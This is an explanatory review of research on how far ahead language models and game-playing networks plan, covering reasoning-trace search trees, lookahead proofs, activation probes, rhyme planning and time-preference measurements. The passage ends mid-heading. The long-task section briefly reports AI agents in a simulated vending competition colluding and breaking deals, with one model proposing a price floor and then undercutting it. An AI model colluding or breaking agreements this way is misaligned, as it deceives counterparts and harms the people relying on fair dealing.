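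*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran this check with the game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game probably appears less often online than chess, so language models are less likely to have memorized good moves. Psychologists had also already modeled how people play it.

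The researchers held a tournament among 27 models, counting a few networks twice because they played at two levels of reasoning effort. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. For 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the developers release only summaries of the reasoning. The other 14 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, produced 9,696 complete reasoning traces.

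GPT-5 then converted each trace into a search tree. The first level holds the moves that the model that wrote the trace considered for itself, the second holds the replies it expected from its opponent, and so on. Each level is one ply, a single move by one player. The researchers compared 140 of these trees with trees they had made by hand. GPT-5 got the maximum depth right in 98.6% of cases and the whole tree exactly right in 75%.

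The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies (1.00 to 3.48 across models), so a typical trace covered the model's own move and sometimes one reply. Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also searched more and won more at high effort than at medium effort, with the same network. Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, seemed to matter more than depth. Once the researchers accounted for breadth, depth didn't help predict the win rate. That is weak evidence on its own, because depth and breadth rose together and there were only 14 entrants.

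### From a tree to a move

To find out how the language models used their trees, Chen and colleagues fitted several simple decision rules to the models' moves. Every rule uses the same heuristic h, a quick score for any board position. The heuristic counts features such as pieces near the centre and unblocked rows of two or three, and weights them to fit each language model's choices.

The full-tree rule applies h to the last position in each written line and passes the scores back to the first move. It takes the highest score where the model is to move and the lowest where the opponent is. The myopic rule applies h to the position just after each candidate move and ignores everything deeper. The discount rule mixes the two:

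V(s) = (1−γ) × h(s) + γ × (value of the best continuation for whoever is to move).

With γ at 0 this is the myopic rule, and with γ at 1 it is the full-tree rule.

Suppose move A leads to a position that looks worth 5, but the model has written down a reply that lowers it to −3. Move B leads to a position that looks worth 2, with a reply that lowers it to 1. The model picks A under the myopic rule and B under the full-tree rule. Under the discount rule, A is worth 5 − 8γ and B is worth 2 − γ, so the model picks A if γ is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

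Despite its name, this γ resembles the λ of a λ-return more than a discount factor, because the weights on the positions along a line add up to 1 whatever γ is. A low γ means that the model evaluates a move by the position right after it, not that a later win counts for less.

One model produced too few usable trees to analyse. The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all of the other 13. On turns where only one of the two rules was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. Rules that chose among the written candidates still did better than one that ignored the tree and scored every legal move, so the trees carried some information.

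The result partly depends on the heuristic. When the researchers replaced it with a more general set of features, the myopic rule still did better, and γ was 0 for ten models. But γ was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. At 0.44, a player in the example would slightly prefer B.

The full-tree rule may also have been at a disadvantage. The 140 hand-checked traces contained 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies to them, so the rule often compared a position after the opponent's reply with one before any reply. This could make the most closely examined moves look worse. Chen and colleagues tested their fitting method on simulated players, and it correctly distinguished full-tree players from myopic ones using the trees of 12 of the 13 models. The test doesn't cover players that use deeper lines selectively, for example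 only to rule out losing moves.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A second experiment tested whether the reasoning trace affected the chosen move in three of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a trace with the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it discussed. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the model that wrote it, and asked for a move without further reasoning. The table shows how often the move changed in each model. The last column gives the results of the same edits to the longest discussion of a rejected move.

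| Edit to the trace | Chosen move's paragraphs | Rejected move's paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the final decision and everything about the move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Put back paragraphs that discuss only the candidate move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also put back paragraphs that discuss only the opponent's reply | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. The written reasoning therefore affects the move, but the shallowest paragraphs are nearly enough to restore the original one.

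However, the restored paragraphs can include verdicts based on deeper analysis. A model might work through five plies and then write that the move looks safe. Because this verdict mentions only the candidate move, it is restored to the trace without the analysis behind it. The experiment therefore shows that the model can make its final choice without the deeper lines, but those lines may still have influenced the verdict. The fitted rules are better evidence of whether they did, since verdicts based on deep lines should have made the full-tree rule more accurate.

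### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues contrast the models' 1.78 plies with a depth of 4 to 6 for people, a figure from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). Nobody can observe a person's search tree directly, so the researchers fitted a search program to each player's moves and measured the length of the best line in the program's tree.

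The two numbers measure different things. Noise builds up along each line the program searches, so it plans the first few moves concretely and later ones only loosely. It often keeps searching after its decision has settled. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that people's own accounts and some earlier studies suggest a lower depth. The human figure could therefore include much search that doesn't affect the move, the kind of search that the pruning experiment removed from the models' traces. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they obtained their trees differently.

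They also write that human expertise rests mainly on deeper search, but the earlier study only partly supports this. Thirty people gained about 90 Elo points in playing strength over five sessions. In the fitted program, deeper planning accounts for 36 of those points and fewer lapses of attention for 46. The role of search in chess is still in dispute, according to a review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*. Some experiments found that experts search no differently from novices but recognise patterns better. In others, time pressure hurt experts more than novices, as we would expect if experts relied more on search.

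The full-tree rule predicted people's moves better than the myopic rule did, the reverse of the result for language models. So people and language models probably do differ, though the depth figures don't show by how much. The difference may not hold for current models. The analysis covers one game and 14 entrants from 2025 or earlier, all but one of them open-weight.

### Why a model might ignore its own forecast

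Chen and colleagues offer three explanations, and more than one could be true. The network may be unable to carry a value back from the end of a line to its first move when the relevant text is spread over a long trace. It may have learned to evaluate moves in some other way, such as by detecting obvious threats. Or it may have learned not to rely on its predictions of later positions, which would be sensible for the same reason that a planner with an inaccurate model should use a shorter horizon.

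Giving the model the correct board after each move it considers could distinguish the first explanation from the third. If the model neglects deeper lines because it gives its own forecasts little weight, which is as-if discounting, it should start using those lines. If it can't pass values back from later positions to earlier moves, accurate boards would help little.

Experiments on much simpler puzzles provide some evidence for the first explanation. In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) trained a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters to solve block-stacking problems, mazes and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. The model wrote out a search and then a final plan. In one version of the training data, each search step stated which earlier position it continued from, while in the other the model had to work this out from context.

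After reinforcement learning, the model without these labels failed on 5% of mazes and 14% of Sokoban puzzles. In 94% of the failed mazes and 71% of the failed Sokoban puzzles, the positions it had written down contained a path to the goal, but its final plan was wrong. With labels, the model solved every maze and block problem. It still failed on 10% of Sokoban puzzles, but it had written down a path to the goal in fewer than half of those.

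In these failures, the model's forecasts were good enough, but it didn't use them. Labels that made the search easier to follow removed much of the problem. The comparison may overstate the problem, though, because Kang and colleagues counted a path as found if the visited positions could be joined into one, even if the model without labels hadn't connected them. The searches also followed a rigid format that ordinary reasoning doesn't have.

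### Does reasoning amount to greedy choice?

A broader argument comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They claim that step-by-step reasoning can't support long-range planning, however good each step is, and they prove three propositions about agents that choose actions by a local score:

1. Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest score. For any pair of actions that it scores differently, there is an environment where the lower-scored one leads to a reward of M and the other leads to nothing. M can be as large as we like, so the loss has no limit.
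2. Keeping several candidate paths, a method called beam search, doesn't solve this. If the agent keeps the best eight, nine worthless actions with higher scores are enough to push out the good one.
3. In environments like the first, an agent that simulates one step further sees the reward of M and chooses correctly.

Wang and colleagues also show how a longer but still limited lookahead can fail. If an agent counts only the rewards of the next k steps in a task of H steps, its loss in the worst case is at least

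R × ⌊(H−1)/(k+1)⌋,

where R is the largest possible reward for one step and the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that looks three steps ahead can therefore miss ten of the largest rewards in a 41-step task. In this construction, each reward lies just beyond the agent's view.

The proofs are sound, but they depend on choosing an environment where the score is wrong. If the score were an accurate value function, taking the highest-scored action would be optimal without lookahead. A planner that looks ahead also relies on a score for its simulated paths, and that score can be wrong too. The propositions therefore show the harm a bad score can do, but not that the scores behind a language model's choices are bad.

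A larger problem is that Wang and colleagues define a reasoning-based policy as one that takes the action with the best immediate score. A language model that writes "if I take this road, the bridge will be closed" before it chooses a road fits this definition only if the sentence has no effect on the choice. Only an experiment can show whether such sentences have an effect. The four-in-a-row study supports Wang and colleagues' view for one game.

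### Traps and three-step lookahead

In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues had language models answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, a model moves from the film to the director and then to a town. The researchers made sure that every graph contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not cause a failure.

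They also looked for trap actions at the first step. A trap has one of the highest immediate scores but makes the answer unreachable or much further away, while at least one other first step still leads to the answer. An agent that went by immediate scores chose a trap 55.6% of the time, and beam search did so 71.9% of the time. These rates are high partly because an action had to score well to count as a trap. Simulating two steps lowered the rate to 23.6%, which is more informative. When the researchers forced every agent to take a correct first step, all the methods did equally well, which suggests that the early choice caused most of the difference between them.

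FLARE, the paper's proposed method, adds a tree search to the language model. At each decision, the model generates up to eight actions, and the search runs 16 simulations of up to three steps each. The model then scores whole simulated paths by comparing them with each other. The search passes these scores back to the first actions, and the agent takes the best one and plans again from the new position. FLARE lowered the trap rate to 17.8%. After a first mistake, it still reached the answer 29.7% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the agent that used immediate scores.

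The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in three sets of questions, averaged over four language models and two agent programs.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate score | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

In five of six comparisons, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did better using FLARE than the much stronger GPT-4o did using immediate scores. However, knowledge graphs are ideal for such a method. The agent can read the graph, so its simulations are always correct, and most answers are only a few steps away.

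Results are less clear-cut on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. On 200 of these tasks, an agent that alternated between reasoning and acting succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without any search program, a difference from FLARE of less than one task. Wang and colleagues class this model as having partial lookahead, which implies that written reasoning can do some planning after suitable training.

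### Training a model to forecast before it acts

Instead of adding a search program, researchers can train the model to make better forecasts and use them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this with a 2-billion-parameter model in *Internalizing the Future*. Before each action, the model writes a short forecast of what will happen and an estimate of its chance of success. This written estimate serves as a value function.

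Before reinforcement learning, teaching the model only the format of such forecasts lowered its average score on seven sets of search questions from 38.2 to 37.4, and the model often wrote plausible forecasts that were wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore first trained the model on a very large collection of agent transcripts, then taught it the format in a second stage. At random points in the transcripts, they inserted a summary of what came next, so the model had to learn to predict it.

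In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for completing the task, for predicting milestones that it later reached, and for estimating its chances honestly. The reward for an estimate q is

I − (q − I)²,

where I is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance is 70%, an estimate of 70% earns 0.49 on average, while an estimate of 100% earns 0.40. Overconfidence therefore costs the model reward.

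The next table gives scores for five versions of the model after reinforcement learning. The mathematics column is the average percentage correct on three years of the AIME competition.

| Early training on forecasts | Writes forecasts before acting | Search questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 46.1 | 28.0 |
| No | Yes | 47.0 | 28.0 |
| Yes | No | 45.2 | 27.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 49.1 | 28.4 |
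| Yes | Yes, with rewards for accuracy | 50.6 | 29.5 |

The early training helped only when the model also wrote forecasts, so the written forecast itself appears to matter, at least for search questions. The gains in mathematics are small.

Higher scores when a model writes forecasts don't prove that it acts on them, since writing more text before acting may help whatever the text contains. A good test would be to replace a forecast with one from a different attempt. If the model's next action stayed the same, the forecast's content would not explain the improvement.

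### Long tasks in late 2026

Language models have improved very quickly at long tasks. If they ignored everything beyond the next step, we would expect them to do badly at such tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in games it has never seen and measures how efficiently it learns the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. By the middle of the year, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. His post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize results for GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3% on the same set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. This 30-point difference shows that a score can depend heavily on the program around the model.

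The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Tests with simulated businesses run for longer still. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, over many millions of tokens. In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according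 to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

These scores show that agents can keep working towards a goal for a long time, but they don't measure how far ahead the agents look. During the vending competition, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. An agent thinking only about that day's sales might do this, but so might one that had planned from the start to undercut its rivals.

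### Succeeding without looking far ahead

An agent can do well over a long task with little lookahead if it can correct its mistakes. Suppose a task takes 200 decisions and each has a 1% chance of an error that would spoil the result. An agent that never repairs an error succeeds 13% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, it succeeds 82% of the time, even though its forecasts are no better. A coding agent that runs the tests after every change works this way.

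An agent using a good heuristic can also account for later consequences without simulating them. Suppose a vending machine sells 20 drinks a day and deliveries take five days. An agent that reorders whenever stock falls to 100 will never run out, though it only looks at today's stock. If deliveries slow to eight days, the machine stands empty for three days, and the agent can raise its threshold to 160. The original rule relies on someone's earlier forecast of the delivery time, and replanning updates that forecast when it fails.

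The four-in-a-row results are consistent with this. Among the models Chen and colleagues analysed, those that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games. A player that always blocks three in a row avoids many losses without simulating them. MuZero likewise needed almost no search to play Atari well. People may plan similarly. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a theory called plan-until-habit, in which a person simulates a few steps and then relies on learned values for the rest.

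A shallow written search, like a short rollout, makes an agent myopic only when the heuristic undervalues later outcomes. Replanning can make up for that only if the agent gets a warning in time. Neither shallow search nor replanning helps much when the agent can't reverse a decision and the harm appears months later, as with a bad two-year lease. The trap actions in the knowledge graphs were a small example, since agents that used immediate scores rarely recovered from a first mistake.

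High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to explain by heuristics alone, because the games are new and the scoring penalises inefficient trial and error. Models that do well must learn quickly how a game works, and they probably use that knowledge to predict the results of their moves. They may also look ahead in their activations, the numbers inside the network, without writing anything down. The score doesn't measure how many steps ahead they predict.

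A more direct test would use decisions where the best first move depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In four-in-a-row, researchers could collect positions where searching two plies ahead gives a different best move than searching eight. In a simulated business, they could offer a non-cancellable contract that is profitable for a month but ruinous by the end of the year. Both tests need only the agent's choices, so they would also work for models whose developers don't release the full reasoning.

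## What a network's activations hold about later steps

A model's written reasoning, and the search trees that researchers extract from it, show only the forecasts that the model puts into words. Its activations may hold others. The best evidence for these unwritten forecasts comes from game-playing networks, which produce no written reasoning.

### Reading a forecast and changing it

A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. To find out whether a chess network's activations contain its move after next, researchers run the network on thousands of positions, record the activations at one layer, train the probe to predict the later move from them, and test it on new positions. A linear probe gives each possible answer a score of w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are fitted for that answer in training. It then picks the answer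 with the highest score.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The probe may have computed the answer itself, so researchers also train one on a network with random weights or on the raw input for comparison. Later outputs may also be predictable even when producing them requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that counts in twos, where a probe could probably predict many of the later outputs.

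In an intervention, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes too. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. They can also set activations to zero (ablation) or add a vector that represents a particular feature (steering). Because any large disturbance can damage a network's output, they compare the result with that of a random or unrelated change. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires both kinds of evidence in its definition of planning, so a feature has to encode a later token and also influence it.

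### Lookahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with tree search. They used only the policy network, which takes one board position as input and gives each legal move a probability. Without the search, any lookahead had to happen within one pass through the network's 15 layers. The network keeps separate activations for each square, so the researchers could examine those for the squares where later moves would land.

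They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. Their probe predicted the player's next move, two plies after the current one, with 92% accuracy. On a copy of the network with random weights, accuracy was 15%.

The researchers replaced some of the network's activations with those from a slightly altered board. Doing this at the square where the later move would land reduced the odds of the correct current move by enough, on average, to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They also tested every other square except the altered one and the current move's destination, and the most influential of these would lower 50% only to about 37%. About 1.5 million numbers in the network each control how much information flows from one square to another. One of them controls the flow from the later move's square to the current move's square, and in more than 10% of puzzles,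 setting that number alone to zero would lower 50% to 18% or less.

The puzzles were chosen to favour lookahead, and many involved sacrificing a piece. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The experiments therefore show that the network looks ahead in sharp positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though its lookahead varies greatly between positions.

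A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer into move probabilities to see what the network would have played had it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. After filtering the puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

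The lookahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe identified the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and blocking the same flow of information still made the winning move less likely. But 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safer moves. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

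### Plans for a whole episode in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing game. The agent has no built-in model of the game or search program. It passes its activations through the same layers three times before each move, so it has some time to compute.

For every square on the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either prediction could also be "never". The predictions covered the rest of the episode rather than a fixed number of moves. The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw board, and their predictions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends and became more accurate when the researchers made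 the agent wait before moving.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route, and added vectors to the agent's activations to steer it towards the long one. The agent walked the long route in 90–99% of levels, depending on the layer they changed. In levels where the routes were for a box, it pushed the box along the long one in 56–81%. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 28–34% of the walking levels and 4–32% of the box levels.

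Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the plan more precisely in another agent of the same design. They found groups of activations that each represent movement in one direction. Some predict moves well up to about 10 steps ahead, and others until the end of the episode. Erasing what these groups had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 58 percentage points, while doing the same to the remaining groups cut it by about 10 points. Changing the groups also controlled the agent's own movements more reliably than changing the directions found by probes (53% versus 21%). The probes had partly relied on activations correlated with the plan that did not drive it.

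### How far ahead language models' activations reach

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two language models as the models reasoned through 12 kinds of task. They used Qwen3-32B as released and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks. They treat the second model as an upper bound on how far ahead such a model plans.

The probe predicted each of the next eight tokens from the activations at one token. A prediction counted as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five guesses. For the specially trained model, accuracy was above 50% only for the next two tokens. It stayed high for more distant tokens on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern, such as counting digits one by one. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B.

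The probes were also used to predict the final answer. One task asks whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times. As the trained model counted, the probe's accuracy stayed close to chance (50%) until the last digit, then jumped to 97%. On general-knowledge questions, an early probe did better than chance but was less accurate than the model's own answer without written reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan for reaching it.

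Predicting exact tokens is a strict test, because a model could have selected its next argument but not the words. The odd-or-even result also has a simple explanation other than neglect of the future. The network can't count that many digits in one pass, so it has no answer to store until it has finished counting. Xu and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so their results show what a probe can read from them but not whether the model uses that information.

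### Choosing the rhyme first

Rhyming verse is a useful test because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". According to Hanna and Ameisen, the model's next line ended in "rabbit", and a feature for that word was active before the model wrote the line. Changing such features changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

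Hanna and Ameisen define planning by these two effects. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits.

They found both in Qwen3 models on a very short task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The largest model they analysed (14 billion parameters) chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Ablating the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in failed cases made it more likely.

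In couplets, the same models often planned forward by choosing a rhyme in advance. They mostly did not plan backward, which would mean wording the line to lead up to that rhyme. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line gave the second line the new rhyme in about 40% of cases for the larger models. If the steered models had also prepared for that rhyme, their new wording should have made the rhyme easier to complete than the original wording did, but the change in wording made no clear difference.

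Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, where they call implicit planning a universal mechanism. They steered many models at the end of the first line, and this changed both the rhyme and the words before it, even in models with only 1 billion parameters. However, the words can change without leading into the rhyme any better, and Hanna and Ameisen tested for that improvement.

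The position of the change also matters, because a model can reach the end of the next line, attend back to "fright", and write "night" without having chosen a word in advance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore compared the last word of the first line with the line break after it. In the largest models of all three families they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then patched in activations from a line with a different rhyme, at all layers at once. The table shows how often the model switched to that rhyme.

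| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. In the other models, a probe there would have suggested a plan that had almost no effect on the poem. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. The experiment used only five pairs of lines. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break may hold only the required sound, not a chosen word.

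### Does predicting the next token require looking ahead?

Blondel and colleagues (2025) argue that it does. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, summarise their result as an equivalence between next-token prediction and models that score whole sequences. The basic idea follows from how probabilities add up:

P(next token is x) = the sum of P(s) over all continuations s that begin with x.

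Suppose "an accountant" has a probability of 70%, "a bookkeeper" 20% and "an auditor" 10%. The right probability for "an" is then 80%. A model that always gets such probabilities right behaves as if it had considered every continuation, so training it to predict the next token accurately in effect trains it to look ahead.

The equivalence concerns a model's outputs, however, and we can infer little from it about how a real network computes them. A network could learn from word frequencies that "an" often follows "financial records is", without representing any profession. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that networks learn to plan only after they run out of easier ways to improve their predictions. Ordinary training also reduces the pressure to plan, because it always supplies the correct earlier words. A model that fails to predict "an" still sees "an" in the text before it has to predict "accountant".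 In reinforcement learning on its own output, a model has to continue from the words it chose, so this training may encourage more planning.

Yan and colleagues accept the equivalence and explain why planning still falls short in practice. A prompt written by a person differs slightly from the text a model would produce, so the model is less certain what kind of response fits, and its first plan relies on general expectations. As it generates text, its uncertainty falls and the plan changes, so activations from early in the response predict later tokens poorly, even if the model followed its best plan at every step.

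To test this, they asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to guess the heights of random people, 60 guesses in a row. At first, activations only weakly predicted the output eight tokens later. By the end, they explained nearly 80% of its variance in one model and almost all of it in the other. This fits the theory, but a model that had slipped into a repeating pattern, like the one that counts in twos, would produce the same result. The prompt asked for independent guesses, but the models may not have made them.

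The second experiment is less convincing. The models continued a list of random numbers drawn from a known distribution, and then a list they had generated themselves. The theory predicts a smaller initial error with the second list. Llama's first number moved significantly closer to the true average in three of seven conditions and significantly further away in two. For Qwen, none of the differences was significant.

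Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish features that a network computes for later tokens from features that it computes for the next token and that happen to help with later ones. In a story about a storm, for example, a "weather" feature helps to predict the next token and many tokens after it. Probes and ablations that test only later tokens can't separate the two cases, because the feature predicts and influences those tokens in both. Researchers also have to check whether the feature helps with the next token. If it doesn't, the network probably learned it for the later ones.

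### Forecasts of reward

A network can predict its own next moves or words without predicting how good the outcome will be. The studies of rhymes, articles and heights concern only the prediction of later text, and the chess and Sokoban probes decode moves. Whether a network is myopic also depends on how it forecasts reward, and these studies provide less evidence about that.

Leela has a second output, which predicts the result of the game. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. These ratings came from running the network on each resulting position, so they may not have been available when it chose its move. But they rule out the explanation that the network misjudges the position the winning move leads to. The training objective doesn't explain the failures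 either. Leela's policy network learns to imitate a tree search, and in these puzzles an average of 93% of that search's simulations went to the winning move.

The Sokoban agent sometimes looks myopic because it hasn't finished planning. Bush and colleagues placed a box and a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible to solve. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half the levels without waiting. To solve at least half, it needed two steps of forced waiting at length 10 and three at length 14. During the wait, its planned route extended backward from the far end, and when the route reached the entrance, the agent changed its first move. A low discount factor would not produce this pattern, since waiting doesn't bring the far target any closer.

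The agent's preference for short routes has a similar origin. Every step reduces its reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations along a planned route don't weaken with its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its plan grows a few squares at a time and the shorter route connects first. The researchers could use this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A discount factor fitted to the agent's choices would therefore partly measure how fast its plans grow.

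Among the language-model studies, only the one by Xu and colleagues comes close to measuring a forecast of reward, which for right-or-wrong answers is the chance of being right. They ranked responses by the final-answer probe's confidence at the five points in each response where it was most confident. A right response ranked above a wrong one 69% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the best standard measure and 50% for guessing. But the most confident points were mostly near the end of the reasoning, when little was left to predict. The result also doesn't show whether a reward counts for less when it is delayed. Researchers have studied that question through activations that encode time preference.

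## How language models choose between sooner and later rewards

Economists measure time preference by offering people a choice between some money now and more money later. Researchers have given language models similar choices since 2023. Their results differ on whether models are less patient than people, are more patient, or have no consistent preference.

### From choices to a discount rate

A typical question offers $31 today or $85 in 7 days. On a hyperbolic curve, an amount B that arrives after D days is worth B/(1 + kD) today. It equals an immediate amount A when

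k = (B/A − 1)/D,

which is 0.249 per day for this question. An agent that waits has a k below 0.249, and one that takes the $31 has a k above it. If an agent waits here but takes $47 today over $60 in 160 days, its k lies between 0.0017 and 0.249. A questionnaire by the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues has 27 such questions, and the estimate is the k that agrees with the most answers. A reward loses half its value after 1/k days.

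Another method looks for the indifference point directly. The tester raises the later amount until the agent switches, then puts that amount into the formula. A third method asks each question many times and fits a curve to how often the agent waits, for example

P(wait) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(L − S))),

where L and S are the discounted values of the later and sooner rewards, and s measures how closely the choices follow those values.

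These methods can return a number even when the agent isn't discounting. A model that always picks the first option will wait half the time if the tester shuffles the order, which looks like indifference. A model that always waits gets a very low k and a perfect consistency score on the questionnaire, even if it ignores the amounts. Testers need to check that the answers change with amount and delay but not with order. Even a good fit can't distinguish impatience from doubt about the later reward.

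### Less patient than people, then more patient

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as survey participants. The sooner option was always 1,000 units of an invented currency in one month. The later option came 1 to 36 months after that and added interest at an annual rate of 5% to 200%. At 100%, waiting an extra year would earn 2,000 units in total. Neither option was immediate, so a special preference for immediate rewards couldn't affect the answers.

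GPT-3.5's chance of choosing the later reward depended on the length of the delay but not on the size of the reward. No discount rate describes such choices, because an agent with any discount rate will wait if the later reward is large enough. GPT-3.5 could compare amounts, since it responded to them when both rewards arrived at the same time. GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but it was much less patient than people. In the human studies that Goli and Singh used for comparison, all the estimated discount rates were below 100% a year.

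In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to GPT-4o's choices. By June 2026 the comparison with people had reversed, with models discounting the future less steeply than people. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave Kirby's questionnaire to Claude, Gemini and two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (4 and 8 billion parameters). They report discount rates 5 to 8 times lower than the human figure of 0.013 per day, except when Qwen3-4B answered as a heroin user, which gave a rate 3 times lower.

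The two studies also compare models with very different groups of people. At a k of 0.013 per day, $1 today is worth as much as $5.75 in a year. That is an annual interest rate of about 475%, far above the human range in the 2023 study. The models' rates of 0.0016 to 0.0025 per day come to 58–91% a year. The models look very patient next to Kirby's participants, but their rates fall inside the range that Goli and Singh treat as human. Part of the difference may arise because Kirby's questions involve small sums, which people discount more steeply. Some of the apparent change between 2023 and 2026 may therefore come from the choice of human benchmark.

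### The same model measured twice

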